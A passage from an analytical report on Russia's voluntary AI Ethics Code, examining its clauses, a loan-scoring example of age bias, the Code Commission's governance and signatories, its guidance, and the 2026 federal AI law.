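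The word "intentional" limits the firm part of clause 1.4 to deliberate discrimination, which leaves out much of the problem. Krainov told the forum that discriminatory decisions often come from the training data rather than a developer's prejudice, according to Kommersant. A name or telephone number left in the data can reveal someone's nationality, and the algorithm adapts to it. The Alliance's slides promoting the Code, *AI Ethics Code*, give the example of a recruiting tool that favoured men because of patterns in past hiring. That tool would not have breached the firm part of the clause unless its developer meant to exclude women.

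**Outside risk assessment (1.5).** The Code recommends that AI Actors assess the risks of their systems and monitor them over the long term. It also welcomes an assessment by a neutral third party or an official body, but only for "critical applications" and only "in special cases". This assessment must not harm the system's performance or security, and it must protect the developer's trade secrets. Ruslan Ibragimov, an HSE legal scholar who helped draft the Code, considerably overstated this clause when he said that the Code "prescribes the need for an independent assessment" of risks.

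**Telling users (2.5).** The Code encourages AI Actors to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system when this affects their rights and critical areas of their lives, and to let users end the interaction. It does not define "critical areas".

**"Strong" AI (2.9).** The Code recommends cooperation in identifying ways to create universal, or "strong", AI and in preventing the threats it may pose. It also says the state must control the use of such technology. This clause is the strongest evidence in the Code that the document serves the Kremlin's wish for control, but the evidence is weak. The clause covers only the use of strong AI, not its development, and creates no licence, inspector or procedure. Most people at the forum also thought strong AI was distant, with estimates from seven years to several decades.

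**Human supervision (3.1).** AI Actors should provide human supervision of every AI system, to an extent that depends on its purpose. For example, they can record important human decisions or keep logs of the system's work. They should also enable a person to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions by the system, "where reasonably applicable".

**Responsibility (3.2).** AI Actors must not hand moral choices to an AI system or shift responsibility onto it. A person, which can mean a company, must always answer for the consequences. The Code recommends that the participants work out who is responsible for what. It does not divide responsibility among owners, developers and data suppliers, although the reported 2019 draft of the National Strategy had proposed this.

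**Competition (5).** The clauses under this principle recommend honest comparisons between systems, warnings about critical vulnerabilities, wider access to data and shared national software libraries. They are much milder than the heading, which sounds like permission for large companies to put industrial policy ahead of fair markets. The stated aim of the first clause is fair competition, and because clause 1.3 requires compliance with the law, the heading cannot excuse a breach of competition law. If companies followed the recommendation on data, Sber would have more data to share than most.

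### An example: scoring loan applicants

Suppose a bank that has signed the Code uses a model to decide on loans. The model approves 70 per cent of applicants aged 30 to 50, but only 45 per cent of those over 60 with the same incomes and repayment records. Suppose also no law settles the matter.

Under clause 1.4, whether the bank has breached the Code depends on how the gap arose. If managers secretly set the model to turn older people away, the discrimination is intentional and breaches the Code. If the model learned the pattern from old lending data, the bank has not breached the firm rule, provided it took measures to rule out intent. The Code only recommends that the bank look for the bias and correct it. If the bank announces that applicants over 60 face a higher threshold, the exception for declared segmentation appears to protect it. An applicant could object that the exception covers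 "users" and that the user of a scoring model is the bank, but the Code does not settle who counts as the user.

The clause also leaves unclear whether a bank that tests the model, finds the gap and keeps using the model is discriminating intentionally. If so, a cautious bank has a reason not to run the test that the clause recommends.

The other clauses add less than one might expect:

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
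|---|---|---|
| 1.5, risk | The bank is encouraged to assess the model's effect on people's rights; an outside check is welcome in special cases | Whether lending is a "critical application", and who decides that a case is special |
| 2.5, disclosure | The bank is encouraged to tell applicants about the model and let them end the interaction | Whether every loan counts, and whether an applicant who opts out gets a human decision |
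| 3.1, supervision | A person should be able to reverse a significant decision, where reasonably applicable | Whether the bank must review each refusal, or only those that applicants dispute |
| 3.2, responsibility | The bank or another person must answer for the outcome | How to divide responsibility if the bank bought the model from a supplier |

The Code gives the rejected applicant no right to an explanation or an appeal. A signatory could keep using this model without changing how it treats older people and still reasonably claim to be following the Code.

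Alexander Tormasov, the rector of Innopolis University, proposed a stricter approach at the forum, in which developers would back any claim that a technology is ethical with a series of tests. His example was a loan algorithm whose approvals should not depend on sex or nationality. Different people would write the tests, run them and check the results, and a special commission would decide which results were acceptable. His university signed the Code, which contains no such tests.

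### The case for soft law

The drafters wanted soft law, which parties agree to follow but no court or regulator enforces. Vedyakhin argued that people distrust AI because they often cannot see how it reaches decisions, and that rules for its ethical use would build the trust the industry needs to grow. Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of MTS, said that business should restrain itself without waiting for binding regulation. Krainov thought the Code would help developers avoid repeating known mistakes, and added that it also let companies tell the public "we are good".

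Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, all of Sber, observe that countries are wary of universal AI laws and prefer more flexible rules. They describe Russia as combining legislation, ethical principles and technical standards to balance support for innovation with protection of the public interest. In their account, the Code covers matters that the law does not yet address. Some liability questions are now covered by law. Since 2024, companies that test AI under Russia's experimental legal regimes, which suspend some ordinary rules, have had to insure themselves against harm to people and property. They trace that law to presidential instructions and not to the Code, so it is weak evidence that non-binding rules become law.

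*The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022) gives a less flattering explanation, based on 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. It finds that large technology companies strongly influenced the country's AI rules and saw a chance to avoid oversight by "washing out" concrete measures. The government deliberately allowed this because it believed putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. The study calls the result a "regulatory gift", which could allow companies to appear ethical without changing what they do.

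The finding concerns Russia's approach as a whole, but it fits the Code's wording. The Code covers only intentional discrimination, makes an exception for declared segmentation and protects trade secrets, all of which favour companies that develop or use AI. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2023. They present this as a sign that regulation is not holding back AI, but the same result would also be expected if developers had to do little to comply.

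### Is the wording too vague?

In August 2022 Ludmila Bogatyreva, head of the digital solutions department at the agency Polylog, criticised the Code for its many vague phrases. According to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, she cited human supervision "where reasonably applicable" as an example and asked what the criteria were. She said general guidance was important, but the market had a greater need for clear and specific rules.

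Her example is a little unfair, because in the Russian text the phrase qualifies only the duties of transparency and human reversal, while the duty to supervise applies to any AI system. A code that covers chatbots, medical software and driverless lorries could hardly set one threshold for them all, and its preamble allows particular industries to write more detailed versions. Finance has had one since July 2025, when the central bank sent financial institutions its own advisory code. It recommends that they tell clients when they are dealing with AI and let them refuse, according to the Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025). This recommendation is firmer than clause 2.5 because it applies whether or not a critical area of life is at stake.

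These replies are only partly convincing. Laws also use words like "reasonable", but courts interpret them case by case, and no court interprets the Code. The drafters could have listed some critical applications without restricting anyone. Chernyshenko even named precise wording as one of the Code's key principles. Still, vagueness is not the Code's main weakness. The fairly clear word "intentional" narrows the rule on discrimination more than any of the loose phrases Bogatyreva had in mind.

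### Later English editions

The Alliance later published another English text, the *AI Ethics Code*, which removes most of the references to Russia. It requires AI Actors to obey "national legislation" instead of Russian law, and its definition of an AI Actor no longer has a territorial limit. It omits the list of Russian strategies on which the Code is based and two references to "national priorities". It recommends helping to form an international school of AI development instead of a "national school", and it replaces "strong" AI with "general" AI, still under the control of the state.

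Some changes bring the English closer to the Russian. In clause 5.1, for instance, AI Actors who compare systems "are encouraged to" use reliable information, where the 2021 translation had "should". None of the changes tightens the clauses on discrimination, outside assessment or human supervision.

The new edition seems designed for organisations abroad to adopt as their own. In the 2021 text, the AI Alliance runs the commission that admits signatories, but the new edition has a blank line in place of the Alliance's name. Such a design would fit the 2024 revision of the National Strategy, which, according to Neznamov and colleagues, aims to promote Russian ethical standards outside Russia.

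## Who joined the Code and how it has been applied

According to the AI Alliance's 2021 text of the Code, joining is voluntary, and organisations that join agree to follow its recommendations. An organisation applies to the Code Commission, which admits signatories and keeps a public register of them. The organisation should also name an ethics officer, within two months if possible. The officer is responsible for carrying out the Code, answers questions about it, and can set up an internal commission for disputed cases.

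The Code offers signatories one practical advantage. Joining and following it "may be taken into account" when they seek support or deal with other AI Actors. A grant-making body could therefore favour a signatory. The clause does not specify whose support it means or how much adherence should count. It is likely to reward signing more than compliance, because anyone can check in the register whether a company has joined, but checking whether it follows the Code would mean examining its systems.

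### Who runs the Code Commission

*Положение о Комиссии* (2022), the Code Commission's statute, lets the ethics officers elect the Commission's members and chair for two-year terms, with no limit on re-election. Companies share the seats equally with scientific and public organisations. The Alliance runs the secretariat, which organises meetings, counts votes and maintains the register.

Andrey Neznamov of Sber, who had helped draft the National Strategy, chairs the Code Commission. The Code's website, run by the AI Alliance, lists 23 commission members, among them Alexander Krainov of Yandex, a project manager from MTS and an official from the government's Analytical Center. Neznamov is the only member listed as a Sber employee, so the bank cannot outvote the others. But as chair, he has more power than other members because he sets the agenda and each decision needs his approval after the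 vote.

The arrangements for checking compliance are weaker. A working group is supposed to write compliance criteria and then assess signatories against them. Andrey Kuleshov, an analyst at the Center for Global IT Cooperation, heads the group. Its six listed members, including Neznamov, are all listed under organisations that have signed the Code. The statute allows outside experts to join working groups, so the Code Commission could have chosen more independent assessors.

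The statute also gives the Code Commission few ways to find out what signatories do. It can ask them for information, which their ethics officers should provide unless it is confidential. If an officer repeatedly refuses without good reason, the secretariat may ask the organisation to appoint someone else. The heaviest penalty is removal from the register. The Code Commission proposes removals to a Supervisory Board, which brings together government, business, experts and religious organisations.

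Federal and regional government bodies have signed the Code, but the Code Commission does not consider how government, parliament, the courts or the Bank of Russia apply it, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025). For anyone worried about the Kremlin's use of AI, this gap is more serious than the Code's loose wording.

### From 113 signatories to 1,294

Twelve large organisations, including Russian Railways and Sibur, signed at AI Journey a year after the Code's adoption, bringing the total to 113, according to AI Alliance Russia's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. The largest group, 423 organisations, signed at the International Technology Congress in September 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), which cites a government announcement.

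| Date | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 113 | AI Alliance Russia |
| 2023 | More than 200 | AI Alliance |
| September 2024 | 820 | DataGuidance |
| Mid-2025 | More than 900 | Global Digital Forum |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | AI Alliance |

The totals are approximate. Subtracting 423 from 820 leaves 397, but the Alliance had already announced more than 400 signatories by that summer. Its October 2025 list of signatories is incomplete and counts some organisations, such as Rosatom's technical academy, twice.

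Besides technology companies and banks, that list includes dozens of universities, cancer and heart hospitals, the pipeline operator Transneft, the Russian State Library, a soybean research institute, and Volgograd's regional puppet theatre and planetarium. Some corporate groups appear several times, so the number of independent decisions to sign is smaller than the number of names. Sber, for example, is listed along with its medical AI company and its property site Domclick.

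In mid-2025, more than 50 of the signatories were international companies. The Alliance recruited 15 foreign companies at a Russia–Africa forum and other groups in Belarus. In a later round, 33 organisations from 22 countries signed. The Code also has an International Expert Council with 40 members from 23 countries, including Nigeria, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Britain. Many members run small technology or consulting firms, and none of the 40 comes from the United States or China.

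The mass signings show that the Alliance and its partners in government can reach organisations across Russia. They are poor evidence of changed behaviour, because the statute does not require anyone to examine an applicant's AI systems before admitting it. A theatre that hardly uses AI, for example, can comply without doing anything. The best reason to care about the number of signatories is that each new one should have an ethics officer, who might raise a problem that nobody else would. This depends on how much time and authority the officer has, which the register does not show.

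### What the Code Commission has published

The Code Commission has been more productive as a source of advice. A group under Andrey Rego of MTS and Alexey Byrdin of the Internet Video Association wrote its guidelines on recommendation algorithms, which appeared in September 2023, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The Commission for the Implementation of the Code of Ethics* (2023). The Commission has also addressed how driverless cars should behave when a collision is unavoidable. It advises developers of digital imitations of living, dead and invented people to respect dignity and privacy and to obtain consent, according to an AI Alliance summary.

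The Alliance presented a separate code for medicine and healthcare in April 2025. It has also extended the Code to robots in its *Guiding principles for General-Purpose Robots*. It asks developers to build in an emergency shutdown that the user can reach, and to leave final decisions to people where there are substantial risks to rights. It also encourages employers to retrain workers whom robots replace. The document states that robots for sexual or emotional intimacy "are prohibited", but describes all its provisions as advisory. Manufacturers that have not joined the Code could therefore ignore the ban, and a member that broke it would risk little more than removal from the register.

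### The advice on transparency

The guidance can be much more specific than the Code. For example, the November 2023 recommendations, *Прозрачность алгоритмов искусственного интеллекта* ("Transparency of AI Algorithms"), divide disclosure into three stages.

1. When developers first tell the public about an algorithm, they explain what they trained it to do, which measure they optimised, and which data and methods they used. They also report known gaps in the data, error rates in their own tests, and the kinds of cases in which the algorithm does better or worse than average.
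2. Before putting it on the market, even as a pilot, they explain where they do and do not recommend using it. They publish results on public datasets, including disappointing ones.
3. When a particular customer is considering the algorithm, they describe earlier uses with proven results and warn of conditions in which it would work badly for that customer.

In the earlier example, a loan model approves fewer applicants over 60. A developer that followed this advice would disclose that the model was less accurate for older borrowers and, if this was the cause, that the training data contained few of them. The bank would then know about the problem before it used the model, so it would have more difficulty presenting the result as an accident.

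However, the document describes all its recommendations as optional. Developers may withhold information that would expose trade secrets, and may charge the customer separately for the third stage. The document does call some conduct unethical, such as hiding poor results on public datasets or fining customers who withdraw after the first stage reveals serious risks. The rejected applicant gains the least, because they could read the public part of the disclosure, but the bank could follow the recommendations without revealing which model it used.

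### Must people know they are dealing with AI?

AI Alliance Russia's *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Code Commission's longest publication, discusses 42 ethical questions. More than 90 experts contributed. Neznamov was editor-in-chief, Krainov was scientific editor, and the other two editors worked at Neznamov's centre at Sber.

The fourth question is whether people should always know that they are interacting with AI. The White Paper says disclosure is desirable but "should not be applied universally". The Code already gives advice on telling users, and the White Paper adds that developers should never claim that an AI system is a real person and that the system should answer honestly if a user asks.

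Some of the exceptions to disclosure are reasonable, since few people need a warning that a navigation app calculates routes automatically. The weakest exception is for urgent services, and the White Paper's example is medical appointments. It argues that drawing attention to the AI could make people distrust the service and lose its benefits. But in the same chapter it cites a Sber survey in which only 35 per cent of respondents would trust AI to improve their health, and argues that disclosure matters most where trust is lowest. These arguments are hard to reconcile unless the exception covers only booking an appointment. The White Paper's suggestion that developers put the disclosure in a user agreement also fits badly with its advice that disclosure be "explicit, clear and obvious", because most people do not read user agreements.

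The White Paper includes differing expert views on whether people should be told they are dealing with AI. Valentin Makarov, the president of the software association RUSSOFT, thinks they should know because a machine does not reason as a person does. Konstantin Vorontsov, a professor at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, would require every chatbot to say at the start that it is a machine without emotions or intentions. The editors' position is more convenient than either of these for companies, including Sber, which uses AI with millions of customers.

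### Has the Code changed what signatories do?

There is little public evidence that the Code has had an effect. Neither the working group's criteria for compliance nor any results of its assessments seem to be public. The statute requires an annual report to the Supervisory Board on how signatories carry out the Code, but the report need not be published. Such reports may therefore exist, but outsiders cannot verify compliance.

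The news headlines on the Code's website suggest what the Code Commission's priorities are. About half of the nearly 50 headlines announce new signatories, and others cover forums, guidance and an annual awards ceremony. None mentions an expulsion, a finding against a company or a change to a signatory's product. The Code Commission might prefer to handle such cases privately, but then the threat of removal would do little to deter other signatories.

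The public can use the website to ask a question or report unethical use of AI, and the Code Commission promises a reply. It publishes answers to the most important and frequent questions. The two on the site's front page are about disclosure and the reliability of AI-generated information, and neither deals with a complaint against a named company. The statute sets no deadline or procedure for complaints, so the channel is closer to an advice service than an ombudsman.

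The White Paper has one useful example of a signatory's practice. Denis Ozornin, who runs Yandex's assistant Alice, writes that its chat screen warns users about possible mistakes. In voice conversations, Alice tells users who ask that a neural network generates its answers. Both practices are consistent with the White Paper's advice. But Ozornin does not credit the Code with the design, and Yandex may well have done the same without it.

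The Code's effect on Sber is harder to judge. Sber has supplied the Code Commission's chair and three of the White Paper's four editors, but the Code's website gives no example of a Sber product that changed because of the Code. The bank also had its own AI ethics rules before the Code existed, so even evidence of good practice at Sber would not show that the Code had caused it.

### Does soft law lead to binding law?

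Supporters of soft law could argue that this is too early a test, because non-binding rules let an industry find out what works before parliament legislates. The Code Commission is meant to help by proposing improvements to the law. Digital imitations are a promising example. In 2024 the Commission advised developers to obtain consent. In April 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, required written consent for AI-generated images and voices of citizens in election campaigns, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026).

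The sequence fits the argument, but there is no evidence that the deputies drew on the advice, and requiring consent is obvious enough that they could have thought of it themselves. The order was reversed for recommendation algorithms, where the disclosure law of July 2023 came two months before the Code Commission's guidelines.

Critics think self-regulation serves the industry. The interview study that called Russia's approach a "regulatory gift" also describes it as part of a wider policy of removing regulatory barriers to protect local technology companies from sanctions, according to a summary by HKUST (2023), a Hong Kong university. The study presents misleading the public as a possible side effect, not the government's aim.

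The Code also has a diplomatic use. The Alliance has signed a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran and presented the Code in Uzbekistan, and the Foreign Ministry has hosted a meeting of a Committee on AI Ethics. The Global Digital Forum, which held a signing ceremony for foreign partners in June 2025, promotes the Code as a "global focal point". Russia has more to gain from exporting rules than from comparing products, because its models trail the American and Chinese leaders. The Code may still be sincere, but a document that must appeal to governments and companies in many countries is unlikely to become much stricter.

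### Binding rules and other advisers

Other bodies now give ethical advice alongside the Code Commission. The Bank of Russia's advisory code for finance is addressed to Sber without Sber having to join it. That code could influence Sber more than the national Code does, because the Bank of Russia supervises Sber.

Russia has also set up an Advisory Council on Ethics in AI that includes representatives of its traditional religions. The AI Alliance has reported the council's first organisational meeting. The council extends an idea already in the Code Commission's statute, which provided for religious representatives on the Supervisory Board. The White Paper uses the name "national" ethics commission for the Code Commission itself, which remains a voluntary body based at the Alliance.

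The larger change came on 26 July 2026, when Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, Russia's first law devoted to AI. The law "is not comprehensive in nature", according to AEB's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), and covers large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products depend. To qualify, a model must have at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Most of the law was due to take effect in September 2026 and the rest in March 2027, Melnikova (2026) reported in the newspaper Izvestia (*Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий*).

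The law favours "sovereign" models, which may use only Russian components, and "national" models, which may include open foreign ones. Both must respect traditional spiritual and moral values, according to Goncharuk (2026) in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, a report for the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The Code contains a similar request that AI Actors preserve moral, spiritual and cultural values. The law's requirement is legally binding for these models, which gives the state more control over them than the Code did.

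Lawmakers were less demanding about protecting users. The bill originally covered the whole AI market, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). By June it no longer required labels on AI-generated content and only required platforms to let users add them. The drafters also left liability for AI's results to later rules, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The signed version gave developers a further advantage by providing that training Russian models on publicly available material does not infringe copyright.

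These reports do not connect the cuts with Sber or the Code. Still, the Code applies only to matters the law does not cover, so dropping the labels left more to voluntary guidance, including the White Paper's exceptions. A stronger case for soft law would need an example in which the Code's advice on disclosure or discrimination became a duty that a user could enforce.

Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the law's 13 articles are only a framework. According to CNews (2026) in *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России*, the digital ministry published draft rules on 27 November 2026 to add detail to it, written with industry representatives. Under the draft, Russian companies must create national models and train them in Russia. An expert told the radio station Business FM (2026) that the paperwork could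 slow the development of Russian models. The rules were still open for public discussion at the end of November.
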